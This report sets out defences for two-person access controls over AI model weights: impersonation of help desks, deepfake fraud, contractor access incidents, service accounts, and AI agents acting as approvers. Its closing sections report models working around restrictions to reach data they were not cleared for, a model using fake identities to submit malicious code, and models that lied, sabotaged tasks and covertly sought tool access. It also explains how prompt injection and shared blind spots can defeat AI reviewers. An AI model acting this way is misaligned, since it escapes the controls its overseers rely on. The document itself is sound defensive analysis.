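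If staff doubt that a survey about borrowing credentials is anonymous, the lab can have each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can then infer much from one person's "yes". If *y* is the share of people who answer yes, the estimated share who have really borrowed a credential is 2*y* − 1. If 60% answer yes, the estimate is 20%. The method needs a large group, because the coin tosses add noise. With 200 respondents, this estimate could easily be wrong by 14 percentage points in either direction, so the method wouldn't help with a team of eight.

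### Giving people a faster route

New starters are the easiest group to help. The lab knows their start date and team in advance, so it can set up and test their accounts before they arrive. When someone changes teams, the same system should grant the new access and remove the old, with a short overlap for questions about former work. This would have helped the residents who moved every 30 days. If the lab hasn't finished vetting a new employee by their first day, they need work that doesn't require sensitive access, or a well-meaning mentor will log in for them.

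Pooled accounts often exist because the software makes anything else difficult. A 2011 study of clinical-trial sites, *How Strong are Passwords Used to Protect Personal Health Information*, found that staff commonly protected all their files with one password that everyone knew. The file formats allowed only one password per document. Many sites had no formal process for changing shared passwords when people left. On a computing cluster, researchers may share a login because one person can't stop or restart a job that another started. The lab can fix this by letting the project own the job, so that any member can manage it under their own name.

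Sasse and colleagues saw the same problem in offices that encouraged teamwork but gave each employee a separate password and no access to colleagues' files. Someone who fell ill would need a colleague to log in for them and look after their customers. An approver who goes on holiday also needs someone to cover for her. The lab should let her name a deputy from the list of trained approvers for fixed dates, and the deputy should use his own key. The system should reject any deputy whose own requests are awaiting her approval.

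None of this helps with a request that somebody has considered and refused. A refusal should come with a reason and the name of someone who can review it. The lab could also let employees check in a few seconds whether a colleague's request is pending or refused, because someone who says "I'm still waiting for access, can I use yours?" may be telling the truth or may have been turned down.

### Setting a target time for approvals

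Approval has to be quick enough that borrowing a key isn't much easier. At BT, 15 minutes was too long for an urgent job. A lab might start with limits of ten minutes for urgent requests and an hour for the rest, then ask staff whether they still feel the need to borrow keys. Both limits are guesses, and each lab will have to adjust them.

Average response times can hide the delays that lead to sharing. Suppose approvers answer 90 daytime requests in five minutes each and ten night-time requests in three hours each. The median wait is five minutes and the mean is 22.5 minutes, but everyone who made a request at night waited three hours. The lab should therefore report nights and weekends separately and set a target that covers the slowest requests, such as answering 95% of urgent requests within ten minutes.

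Having more approvers on duty will shorten the wait. If each has a 70% chance of answering a night-time call within ten minutes, and they miss calls independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one will answer if two are on duty, and a 97% chance if three are. The system should call all of them at the same time and give the request to whoever answers first. This makes the choice of approver slightly less random, because an accomplice on duty can try to answer first. The lab should therefore check whether the same requesters and approvers are often paired at night.

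A target time also pressures approvers to agree to requests without reading them. The clock should stop when an approver opens a request to review it, and a refusal or a question should count as a full answer. Managers shouldn't rank approvers by speed.

Some decisions can't wait even ten minutes. The 2025 review describes emergency departments where requiring a pharmacist's authorisation for certain drugs caused dangerous delays. The hospitals then allowed staff to override the rule in emergencies and kept the pharmacist's review for everything else. Hassidim and colleagues similarly propose letting any user take one action with the widest permissions, with the system immediately informing a senior doctor or security officer. An emergency override for model weights would need much tighter limits, because a lab can't recall weights once someone has copied them.

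### Binding the credential to its owner

Once the legitimate route works, the lab can make lending difficult, mainly with hardware-bound keys. The system should accept each key only from its owner's laptop, so that a borrower would need both the key and the laptop. Hassidim and colleagues warn that if a hospital introduces smartcards or fingerprint readers before removing the old obstacles, staff will leave the cards for each other or go back to paper. *Locked the Car, Why Not the Computer*, a hospital study from 2021, found smartcards attached to 20% of unoccupied computers.

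The check also has to be quick, because frequent checks are much more acceptable when each takes only a few seconds. The doctor who spent an hour and a half a day logging in must have done so about 90 times. If he could have touched a key for five seconds each time, he would have spent seven and a half minutes a day.

Small design faults can bring the sharing back. Koppel and colleagues describe a records system that refused a new login if the user was still logged in elsewhere, without saying where. A nurse gowned for surgery had to take off her gown or shout for a colleague to log her out. The system could have closed the old session when she opened the new one. The lab should also test every approver's key and fingerprint before the rule takes effect. If one approver signs far more than his share, as did the doctor whose thumbprints the scanner could read, the equipment may not work for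 the others.

### Punishment and reporting

Sasse and colleagues argue that people don't take unworkable rules seriously and soon stop taking security seriously too, so enforcement comes last. They favour punishing the behaviour rather than its consequences once people can comply. An employee who lends a key should face the same response whether or not the borrower steals anything, since the lender couldn't have known what the borrower would do. Sasse and colleagues also want organisations to publicise violations instead of hiding them to save face.

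Punishment discourages reporting, because usually only two people know about a loan and both will keep quiet if they expect to suffer for it. Hassidim and colleagues note that medical staff could be liable both for sharing a password and for failing to report it, which makes honesty risky. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory instead invites reports of workarounds, including those that prevented harm, so that hospitals can learn from them. This approach suits an intern who borrowed a login because hers didn't work, but it suits the NSA employee much less, because he knew about the refusal.

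A lab can combine the two approaches by protecting only some loans from discipline. For the first two months, anyone could report past sharing without penalty, and the lab would replace the credentials and fix the cause. After that, someone who reported a loan within a day would escape discipline if it had only filled a gap in access. The protection wouldn't cover lending an approver's key to a requester or helping someone get around a refusal. Security staff would still examine what the borrower did with the account, because a dishonest borrower might report a loan to make it look innocent.

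Reports of requests that staff turned down are even more useful. If the NSA employee had refused Snowden's request and mentioned it to a security officer, the agency would have learned that an administrator was looking for a way around its decision. Many such requests will be harmless, so reporting one has to be easy and must not count as an accusation. The lab can make refusals less personal by telling staff to answer every request with the same sentence: "I can't lend it, but I'll help you get access."

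The rules have to apply to senior people as well. Sasse and colleagues found that highly paid staff often thought they were too busy for password rules, and that ignoring the rules had become a sign of seniority. If a research director has an assistant approve requests with the director's key, junior staff will soon find out and will judge the rule by what happens to the director.

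## Defending approvers and help desks against impersonation

An approver who never lends her key can still lose control of her account. Sooner or later she will lose the key or break her phone, and someone at the lab will have to give her a new credential. An impostor who convinces that person that he is the approver gets a working credential in her name, and she may notice nothing until her own stops working.

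Account recovery is one of several points where someone can use deception to get past a multi-party control. At each point, the lab relies on an assumption that is usually true.

| Where deception enters | Assumption that fails | Check that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Account recovery | A caller who knows the owner's details is the owner | A call back to a number already on record; recovery in person or through a manager; a second agent |
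| Enrolment of a new device | Whoever is logged in is the owner | Use of the existing key; a waiting period |
| Repeated login prompts | Whoever accepts a prompt started the login | Number matching, or a hardware key |
| An urgent message from a senior colleague | A familiar name, voice or face identifies the sender | A call to the number in the staff directory |
| Hiring | The person who passed the checks will do the work | Meetings in person, repeated after hiring |

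### One help desk behind two approvers

A help-desk agent who can issue a new credential for an account can act as its owner, under the test for independence described earlier. If one agent can reset the credentials of both the engineer who requests access to model weights and the colleague who approves it, that agent can request and approve access alone, which defeats the two-person rule. A larger quorum doesn't help if the same agent can reset every holder's key. A caller who deceives an honest agent gains the same power.

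The lab should therefore stop the ordinary help desk from resetting the accounts of anyone who can request or approve access to weights. A small team can handle those resets instead, with two members agreeing to each one. Nobody on the team should be able to request or approve access. The approval system should also hold a request for review if both the requester and the approver have had a reset in the past 30 days. If each person needs a reset about once a year, this will delay about one legitimate request in 150.

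Requiring a second help desk agent also helps against impostors, provided that each agent checks the caller separately. Suppose an agent wrongly accepts 5% of impostors. An impostor who calls 20 times and reaches a different agent each time has a 64% chance of getting through. If two agents must both accept the caller, each attempt succeeds only 0.25% of the time, and the chance over 20 attempts falls to about 5%. The benefit disappears if the second agent relies on the first agent's note in the ticket that the caller has been verified.

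The team can also prevent repeated attempts by requiring recovery to happen in person after one failed check. A prankster could trigger this restriction by failing a check in an approver's name, but this would do little harm because the approver could keep using her existing key.

### Recovering an account

Two British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op, suffered cyberattacks in the spring of 2025. M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that the attackers got into his company's systems on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation", posing as a particular person whose details they had. Part of the entry involved a third party. M&S estimated it would lose £300 million in profit, before insurance and other recoveries.

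According to an academic's article from King's College London, the attackers who targeted M&S seem to have persuaded a contractor's support desk to reset the password of an account with administrator rights. The article is based on what was known about the attack and has less weight than an official finding. If it is right, an outside company's staff could give an attacker control of one of M&S's most powerful accounts. A lab that outsources its help desk should check which accounts the contractor can reset, and remove its ability to reset approvers' accounts.

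Norman told MPs that 50,000 people worked on M&S's systems and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them. A company of that size needs quick resets, but a lab with 20 approvers can tolerate slow ones for those 20 people.

Details such as an employee number or a manager's name are weak proof of a caller's identity, since an impostor may have bought or stolen them. The help desk agent should hang up and call the employee back on the number in the lab's records. This fails if the impostor has already persuaded someone to change that number, so changing a number should require the same checks as issuing a new key. It also fails if they have taken over the approver's phone line.

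Recovery is safer in person, where staff can compare the approver's face with a photograph they took when she joined. If she is travelling, a manager who knows her well can contact her and confirm the request, as long as that manager has no request waiting for her approval. The lab can avoid many recoveries by registering a spare key for each approver. A spare also makes it easier for her to lend a key, so a guard should keep it in a sealed envelope and record when she collects it.

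Even a good check will sometimes fail, so a newly reset account should have to wait before it can approve anything. During the wait, the system would notify the owner on every device and address it has on file, and also the other approvers in case she is on holiday. The 24 hours RAND proposes for changes to access code may be too short for resets. In the M&S attack, the attackers got in on the Thursday before Easter, and the company noticed them late on the Saturday afternoon. A wait of two working days would have lasted until after the holiday.

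An impostor who already has access to an account may not need the help desk. Someone with an unlocked laptop or a stolen session token could try to register their own device and use it to return later. The system should therefore require the existing key before it accepts a new device, and apply the same notices and waiting period as after a reset.

### Login prompts

Many companies confirm a login by sending a prompt to the employee's phone. If someone has stolen the password, each attempt to use it sends another prompt, and the employee may eventually accept one by mistake or to make the prompts stop.

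With number matching, the login page displays a short number that the employee has to type into her phone. An employee who isn't logging in has no number to type, so she can't approve someone else's login out of habit. The system should also stop sending prompts after a few refusals and alert the security team, because an unexpected prompt often means someone else has the employee's password.

Number matching protects an employee less when she believes she is logging in, as happened in an attack on Twitter in July 2020. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (Cooley, 2020) summarises the findings of the Department's investigation. The hackers telephoned employees, claimed to be from Twitter's IT department and got login details from four of them. As the employees typed the details into a false website, the hackers entered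 them on the real one. This triggered genuine prompts, which some of the employees responded to.

The hackers then took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others, and used them to steal more than $118,000 in bitcoin from the public. A fake website could have displayed the matching number too. A phishing-resistant hardware key would have blocked this method.

The regulator found that Twitter had inadequate access controls and monitoring, and no chief information security officer. A two-person rule might not have compensated for these weaknesses. The hackers had the credentials of four employees, so they could have satisfied any rule that accepted two of the four as a valid pair.

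### An urgent request from a senior colleague

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. According to the South China Morning Post, he then joined a video conference with people he took for the chief financial officer and other company representatives. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that the police heard of the fraud on 29 January, after the money had gone.

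Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after the call. He probably thought that seeing several colleagues was better evidence than a message from one. But all of them appeared in a call that the fraudsters had arranged, so the extra faces added no more protection than the extra signers did at Bybit.

Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that the fraud was discovered only after contact with the company's headquarters. Contacting headquarters before the first transfer could have prevented the loss. Anyone who gets an unusual instruction should check it through a channel the sender didn't choose, such as the phone number in the staff directory. A link, number or meeting invitation in the message may lead back to the impostor.

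For access to model weights, a lab can go further and never treat a call or message as authorization. Even the chief executive would have to file a request with his own key, and the approver would answer it in the approval system. An impostor with a perfect copy of his voice could then only usefully ask the approver to approve a request somebody else had filed. The lab should tell approvers to report any call that asks for this.

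The secrecy in the Arup case also gave the employee a reason not to ask a colleague. A lab should have a rule that nobody, however senior, may ask an approver to keep a request from the security team. An approver can then treat a demand for secrecy as a reason to refuse, without having to judge whether the caller is genuine.

### What AI imitation changes

In August 2026 attackers used AI-generated voices to call employees of several large American investment firms, including Point72, Citadel, Millennium and Two Sigma, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks* (Cohen, 2026). Two Sigma said it had blocked the attempt, and Point72 told investors that its initial review had found no theft of client information.

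Vinod Paul, who runs a company providing security services to hedge funds, told Bloomberg that attackers who could once target 50 organisations can now target 1,000. He has a commercial interest in emphasising the danger, and the figures sound more like an illustration than a measurement. He also said hackers can listen to a call and then copy the speakers' voices, tone and phrasing.

The Twitter hackers succeeded without using AI to imitate a voice. They claimed to belong to a department, so the employees had no particular voice to recognise. AI matters more when the target knows the person being imitated, as an approver usually knows the engineers whose requests she reads. Recognising a colleague on the phone no longer proves much, even at a small lab where everyone knows everyone. Calling the colleague on a number on record works equally well however good the imitation is, so the lab doesn't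 have to track the quality of imitations or rely on software to detect them.

Impostors can also show up in person. In June 2026 Google's security unit described a similar wave of calls to law firms and other professional firms, and Cohen notes that in some cases people walked into offices posing as IT workers. Staff who hand out new keys should therefore check the requester's identity against the lab's own records, even when the request is made in person.

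### A deceived supplier

A lab can also suffer when someone deceives a person outside it. Axios is a free software library that many programs use to send requests over the internet. CPO Magazine reports that attackers tricked its lead maintainer with a faked web conference, and that Microsoft attributed the attack to North Korean hackers. *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* (Willison, 2026) explains that malicious software on the maintainer's computer stole his credentials, which the attackers could then use to publish a harmful version of the library.

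On 31 March 2026 one of OpenAI's automated processes downloaded and ran that version. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the process had access to a certificate that shows customers a Mac application comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole it could have made their own software look like OpenAI's. The company concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that they had altered its software or reached its user data, systems or intellectual property.

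OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration. The process identified an outside component by a label that can point to a new version at any time, instead of naming one exact version, and it set no minimum age for new packages. With these settings, it would in effect run whatever the maintainer's account published, so nobody at OpenAI had to be deceived.

The harmful version was available for only three hours, so a rule that packages must be at least a day old would have kept it out. As with account resets, a delay gives somebody time to notice the deception. The delay also holds up urgent security fixes, so a lab needs a way to skip it, with a second person checking the exact version the lab will use.

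### People hired under another name

All the checks so far assume that the lab knows who its employees are. North Korea places thousands of remote IT workers in Western companies under other people's names, and many of those people lend their names for money. This is credential sharing on a larger scale, because the employer then issues genuine credentials to the wrong person.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three Americans who let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names. The applications passed video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. Each man received the company's laptop at home and installed software that let the worker control it from abroad. One, a serving soldier, earned at least $51,397, and the other two earned at least $3,450 and $4,500.

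A fingerprint check can't detect this arrangement if the person whose name is on the application provides the fingerprints. A location check like Google's may also fail, because these laptops were at the addresses the employers had on file.

Other workers use stolen identities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that two men sentenced in April 2026 helped place workers at more than 100 American companies under the names of at least 80 people. Someone abroad used one of the laptops hosted for these workers to open files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and took export-controlled technical data. In May, the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* announced the seventh and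 eighth sentences in five months for people who hosted such laptops.

These workers mostly want salaries, and none of the cases involved a request for model weights. But the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) reports that most must record their screens to document their work, so nearly all take company data. Two such workers at one lab could also satisfy a two-person control as requester and approver while answering to the same manager abroad.

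The FBI's October 2026 notice advises companies to combine many weak signals, an approach it calls "identity in depth". Paid helpers now appear on camera and give fingerprints, so no single check is reliable. Possible signals include remote-control software on a work laptop and frequent changes of address or bank account. Staff in IT, human resources and security may each see only one of these signals.

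Combining signals also protects honest employees. Suppose a lab has 2,000 remote staff, two of them impostors, and a signal that catches 90% of impostors but wrongly flags 2% of honest staff. The signal will flag about 42 people, of whom only about 4% are impostors. If the lab investigates only people flagged by two such signals, the share rises to about 67%. The second figure assumes that the signals are unrelated among honest staff, which is optimistic because someone who moves house may change both address and bank. The FBI warns that aggressive measures carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees, and that filtering out certain names is unreliable.

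A lab can use a simpler check for the few people who can request or approve access to weights. They should collect their keys in person and work on site at least some of the time, with colleagues who discuss the work with them. A helper paid to attend one interview would find it hard to explain last week's code. The lab should repeat the check when someone moves from ordinary remote work to a post with access, since its staff may never have met them in person.

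### What training can do

Cooley concludes from the Twitter case that companies must regularly train employees to recognise such attempts, but large field experiments suggest that ordinary training achieves little. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Those who were trained immediately after falling for a simulated message had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than an untrained control group. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page.

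*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. Training of this kind did not make employees more resistant to phishing, and those who received it became somewhat more likely to fall for later messages. But when employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails, enough of them used it for the company to detect new campaigns quickly.

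Both experiments tested email, so they don't show how a trained help-desk agent would handle a telephone call. They also taught people to spot deception, which is getting harder as imitations improve. A lab can instead teach its agents a fixed procedure for every call, such as hanging up and ringing the number on record, so that they don't have to judge whether the caller is genuine. Managers have to support agents who follow the procedure even when the caller is a real executive in a hurry.

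The lab can test the procedure with staged calls, much like the fake requests for approvers, as long as no staged call can produce a working credential. These tests can quickly reveal a bad desk, but they can't prove that a desk's error rate is very low. Agents who handle 30 staged calls without a mistake could still be wrong almost 10% of the time. The lab therefore needs to keep the second agent and the waiting period even after a perfect score.

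## Credentials held by contractors, service accounts and AI agents

Contractors, programs and AI agents all hold credentials for a lab's systems, and their entries in an access log can look just like an employee's. When an employee asks for a new key, the lab can compare her face with a photograph it has on file. It often has no photograph of a contractor's engineer, and it can't use this check for programs or AI agents.

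### The Claude Mythos access incident

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic named 12 launch partners, including itself, and gave access to about 40 other organisations. The aim was to give defenders a head start.

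Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen, and the group also gave it screenshots and a live demonstration.

According to the report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the unnamed person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use models and software for that work. The group combined this access with a guess about where the new model was running, helped by details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers. The person said the group only wanted to play with new models. It had kept to tasks such as building simple websites, partly so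 that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The person also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment (Euronews, 2026). It said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that the activity had gone beyond that vendor. It did not confirm who was involved, how they got in or whether they could use other models. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the activity seemed to involve an external development platform and not the system that serves Anthropic's customers.

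It is unclear whether anyone shared a credential. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says the group used the member's "credentials", but the Bloomberg text mentions only the member's "access". If the member lent a login to the others, a hardware key would have made that harder. If the member instead used their own login to reach a model it should not have had access to, authentication worked correctly and the permissions were too broad.

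None of these reports suggests that the group obtained the model's weights. Its members sent prompts to a model on somebody else's servers, so Anthropic or the vendor could end their access by blocking an account, which would not be possible with a stolen copy. A two-person rule for access to weights would not have applied, because the group didn't need the weights to use the model. The group could still have done serious harm while it had access, and the only evidence that it meant no harm comes from the group's side. Its choice of tasks also shows that monitoring only for dangerous prompts will miss an unauthorised user who asks for a website.

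According to VKTR, Anthropic had not said by late April how the group got in or whether the group still had access. No public account of the investigation's outcome seems to have followed. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using two later Anthropic models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of getting around one model's safeguards. That suspicion concerned a different model and method, so it is not a finding about the April group.

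David Lindner, a security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Some invented figures show how the risk grows with the number of people. If 50 partners each authorise 40 people, and one person in 1,000 would share access in a given year, the chance that at least one person does so that year is 86%. With five people per partner, it falls to 22%. CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners* reported a planned expansion. With 200 partners, the chance would be 63% even if each authorised only five people.

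### What a partner's credential should open

Labs can't solve this by keeping outsiders away, because independent evaluators check whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give them "sufficient access, information, time and resources". *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most detailed public work on giving outsiders access safely. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with funding from Google and advice from 39 experts.

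The framework has three levels of access. An evaluator at the lowest level can send prompts and read the answers. The middle level adds partial access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each word, and may allow further training. An evaluator at the highest level can see everything, including the weights and training data.

Hurel and colleagues then rate seven types of access against a list of security risks. Two of the risks, compromised credentials and access that outlasts its purpose, make all the others worse. They rate both high for access to the computers that run the model, where intrusions are hardest to detect and revoke, and medium for access by prompt alone. Model theft is also a medium risk with prompt access, because someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation. The April group's use of Mythos could in principle have led to a partial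 copy, though building a few websites would contribute little toward one. The ratings are expert judgements, which the report calls indicative. They can help a lab decide what to fix first but don't measure how likely a theft is.

To protect credentials, the report recommends hardware keys, the fewest permissions the task allows, monitoring for unusual use, and a review of the evaluator's own security before access begins. Evaluators should also have to report breaches. To prevent lingering access, it recommends automatic expiry, regular checks, an end-of-contract checklist and a search for dormant accounts. The report makes developers responsible for the technical measures, shares most of the rest between developers and evaluators, and assigns none to evaluators alone. Shared duties are easy to neglect, so a contract should name the person at the evaluator who tells the lab when someone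 leaves, and set a deadline for doing so.

Each credential should give access only to the models its holder needs. When a lab puts a new model online, an existing credential should not give access to it until someone adds the model to that credential's list. If Bloomberg's account is right, this default would probably have stopped the group even after it guessed the model's location.

Each person at a partner organisation also needs their own account. A lab that issues one login per organisation is itself creating a shared credential. As with new employees, the lab should have the accounts ready on the first day.

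A lab that lets partners handle weights will need a two-person rule, though the RUSI report doesn't propose one. Two engineers at the same contractor make a poor pair of approvers, because they answer to the same manager and a single administrator may control both accounts. At least one approver should be a lab employee whose account the contractor can't reset, whether or not the lab's policy counts partners' staff as insiders.

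Anthropic tightened its rules for evaluators in August 2026, after its models had reached real computer systems from a third party's test environment that somebody had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate the tests from the internet by default and monitor them in real time. It also asks them to keep API keys outside the test environment, so that neither the model nor an intruder can obtain them there. These rules are meant to contain the model and do little to establish which person at the evaluator is using a login.

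### Accounts that belong to software

In August 2025, Google's security researchers reported that attackers had stolen the tokens that a customer-service chatbot called Drift used to log in to its customers' Salesforce systems. Hurel and colleagues write that the attackers copied large volumes of data and searched it for more credentials, including passwords and keys to cloud accounts. Software has to log in with nobody present, so a thief who uses its token doesn't trigger a prompt that a person could refuse.

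AI labs depend on such credentials. A training job may run for weeks and need to open its data overnight, when nobody is there to touch a hardware key. The lab therefore gives the job a service account and stores the account's password or key where the program can read it. Engineers who might have to restart the job need the credential too, and if one of them pastes it into a script to save time, a dozen people may soon be able to use it.

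If that account copies a file it shouldn't, the log shows the account's name and perhaps a machine. Any of the dozen could be responsible, or the cause could be a fault in the program. Service accounts tend to stay active after their projects end, because nobody is sure what will break if the lab switches one off.

Short-lived credentials remove the need for a key that people know. The system that starts the job confirms which program is running on which machine, then gives that program a credential that expires after an hour and renews automatically. A thief who copies a credential at a random moment can use it for six months on average if the lab replaces it once a year, but for half an hour if the lab replaces it hourly. Hourly replacement helps less against someone who controls the machine, because he can collect each new credential until the lab removes him.

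Every service account should also have a named owner and a deputy. Every few months, the owner confirms that the software still needs the account and each of its permissions. When the owner leaves, the lab transfers the account or closes it. The owner is responsible for what the account can do, but the log still can't show who used it.

When software acts on a person's behalf, the system has to record who that person is. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, describes two ways for a program to act for a user. With *impersonation*, the program gets a token that makes it look exactly like the user. With *delegation*, the token names both the user and the program, so the log can record both. The lab's identity system should sign the token, because a program that could fill in the user's name itself could attribute its actions to anyone. If a job starts on a timer, the log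 can record who wrote the schedule and who approved it.

Delegation can also limit what the program may do. If *P*(*u*) is the set of permissions of user *u*, and *P*(*s*) that of the service account, then the program acting for *u* should have only the permissions they share:

*P*(*u*) ∩ *P*(*s*)

Without this limit, Ana could export weights by asking a program that is allowed to export them. Narrow tools, like the program that compares two copies of a model, are an exception because they exist to do something the engineer isn't allowed to do directly. For these tools, a colleague's approval has to replace the permission she lacks.

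Anthropic says it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It has also retired some shared internal services and now requires its services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. These steps address the right problems, but the company gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many automated accounts can still reach the weights.

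### AI agents and the people who direct them

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line. Agents now write much of the code at AI labs. Anthropic says that by early April 2026 its use of agents had outgrown its traditional methods of access control and monitoring.

The simplest way to run an agent is to let it work in an engineer's session, with all her permissions. It may then change files under her name while she is asleep. The table shows what a log would contain under three arrangements if an agent changed a script at 2:14 a.m.

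| How the agent logs in | What the log shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Under Ana's account | Ana changed the script | Whether Ana or one of her agents did it |
| Under an account that all agents share | An agent changed the script | Who directed it |
| Under its own identity, delegated by Ana | A particular agent, running a particular model, changed the script for Ana | Whether Ana wanted or understood the change |

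Current proposals favour the third arrangement. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending existing login standards with linked tokens that identify the user, the agent and what the user has allowed the agent to do. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST asked companies for comments on how to identify agents, limit their permissions and trace their actions to a person, but it set no requirements. A lab doesn't have to wait for a finished standard, because it controls both the agents and the systems they log in to.

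A separate identity lets the lab give the agent fewer permissions than its user has. An agent that repairs a failing test doesn't need Ana's right to request access to weights. The system itself has to enforce the limit, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that models have sometimes worked around restrictions to reach data they weren't cleared for. Requiring someone to touch a hardware key for every approval also prevents an agent running in an approver's session from approving anything in his name.

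Giving AI agents separate identities creates a new way for one person to satisfy a two-person rule. One person may direct thirty agents. If one agent files a request and another approves it, the log will show two names, but the same person can control both the request and the approval. The approval system should trace each agent to the person directing it and check that the two people are different.

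One agent may control two agent accounts. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a model used fake identities to submit malicious code in a UK government test in July 2026. Only the lab's identity system should be able to create an identity for an agent, and no agent should have permission to request one.

### Whether an agent can be the second party

Suppose the security team runs the approving agent and Ana can't change its instructions. Most written rules would still exclude it, because NIST's definition calls for two individuals. A lab that counts an agent as one of the two has changed its commitment and should say so in its security framework.

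An agent has several advantages in this role. It can read every line of a long request at any hour and answer within seconds, which removes one of the main reasons for lending keys. It doesn't tire, and it has no friendship with the requester to protect. In the Claude Code test described earlier, an automatic classifier blocked dangerous commands far more often than human reviewers did. Anthropic also found that when its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so the flaws stayed in training longer than they should have.

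The main argument against counting agents as separate approvers is that they may not be independent of each other. The model that wrote a change may also review it, and every copy of a model shares its weaknesses. Suppose 30% of harmful changes exploit a weakness that makes all copies miss them, and each copy catches 60% of the rest. One reviewing copy lets through 30% + 70% × 40%, or 58%. As with approvers whose credentials share a weakness, adding more copies can't bring this below 30%. Adding a person who catches half of all harmful changes, including half of those the copy misses, would bring it down to 29%. Using a different model as the reviewer should help too, but two models trained on similar data may share some of the same weaknesses.

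A requester can also attack a reviewing agent in ways that wouldn't work on a person, such as prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the agent in the material it has to read. An injection that works once may work every time, whereas someone who has bribed one colleague still has to bribe the next. An agent can usually judge only the information it is given, so it may miss warning signs, such as that the requester resigned yesterday or that she wants the weights on a public holiday.

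*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat AI agents as possible insider threats. It focuses on US government agencies and contractors, whose insider rules mostly refer to "a person" and so may not cover AI. In research settings, models have lied, sabotaged tasks and covertly sought access to restricted tools, though Pistillo and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove models will behave the same way in real work. They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will be used, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if it evades both. The memo comes partly from Apollo Research, which specialises in such tests and so has an interest in recommending them, but the advice is sound for any agent that approves access to weights.

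A hidden fault in an AI model affects every copy a lab runs at the same time, whereas employees have different motives and a dishonest one is usually an exception. The memo understates this difference when it calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. A lab that discovers a fault of this kind has to suspend every copy at once, so it needs enough trained people to take over the approvals.

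People and organisations can also be held to account in ways an agent can't. An approver who approves a theft may lose her job or go to prison, so she has a reason to read requests carefully. When an agent approves a request, some of the responsibility can pass to the people who chose and tested the agent, but they won't have seen that request. But the threat of punishment did not stop the NSA employee from lending Snowden his certificate, so accountability is a weaker safeguard than it may seem.

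For actions that a lab can't undo, such as copying weights, the safest arrangement is to require approval from two people and also let an agent block the request. The agent can then stop a bad request that both people missed, but it can't approve one on its own. The approvers shouldn't see the agent's verdict until they have given their own, or they may stop reading the requests. If the agent objects, someone other than the two approvers should decide whether to overrule it.

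An agent could reasonably replace the second person for routine actions that are easy to reverse, such as a change to an internal website. It should run on a different model from the one that did the work. Before relying on it, the lab should measure how often it catches planted faults, including faults written to deceive it.

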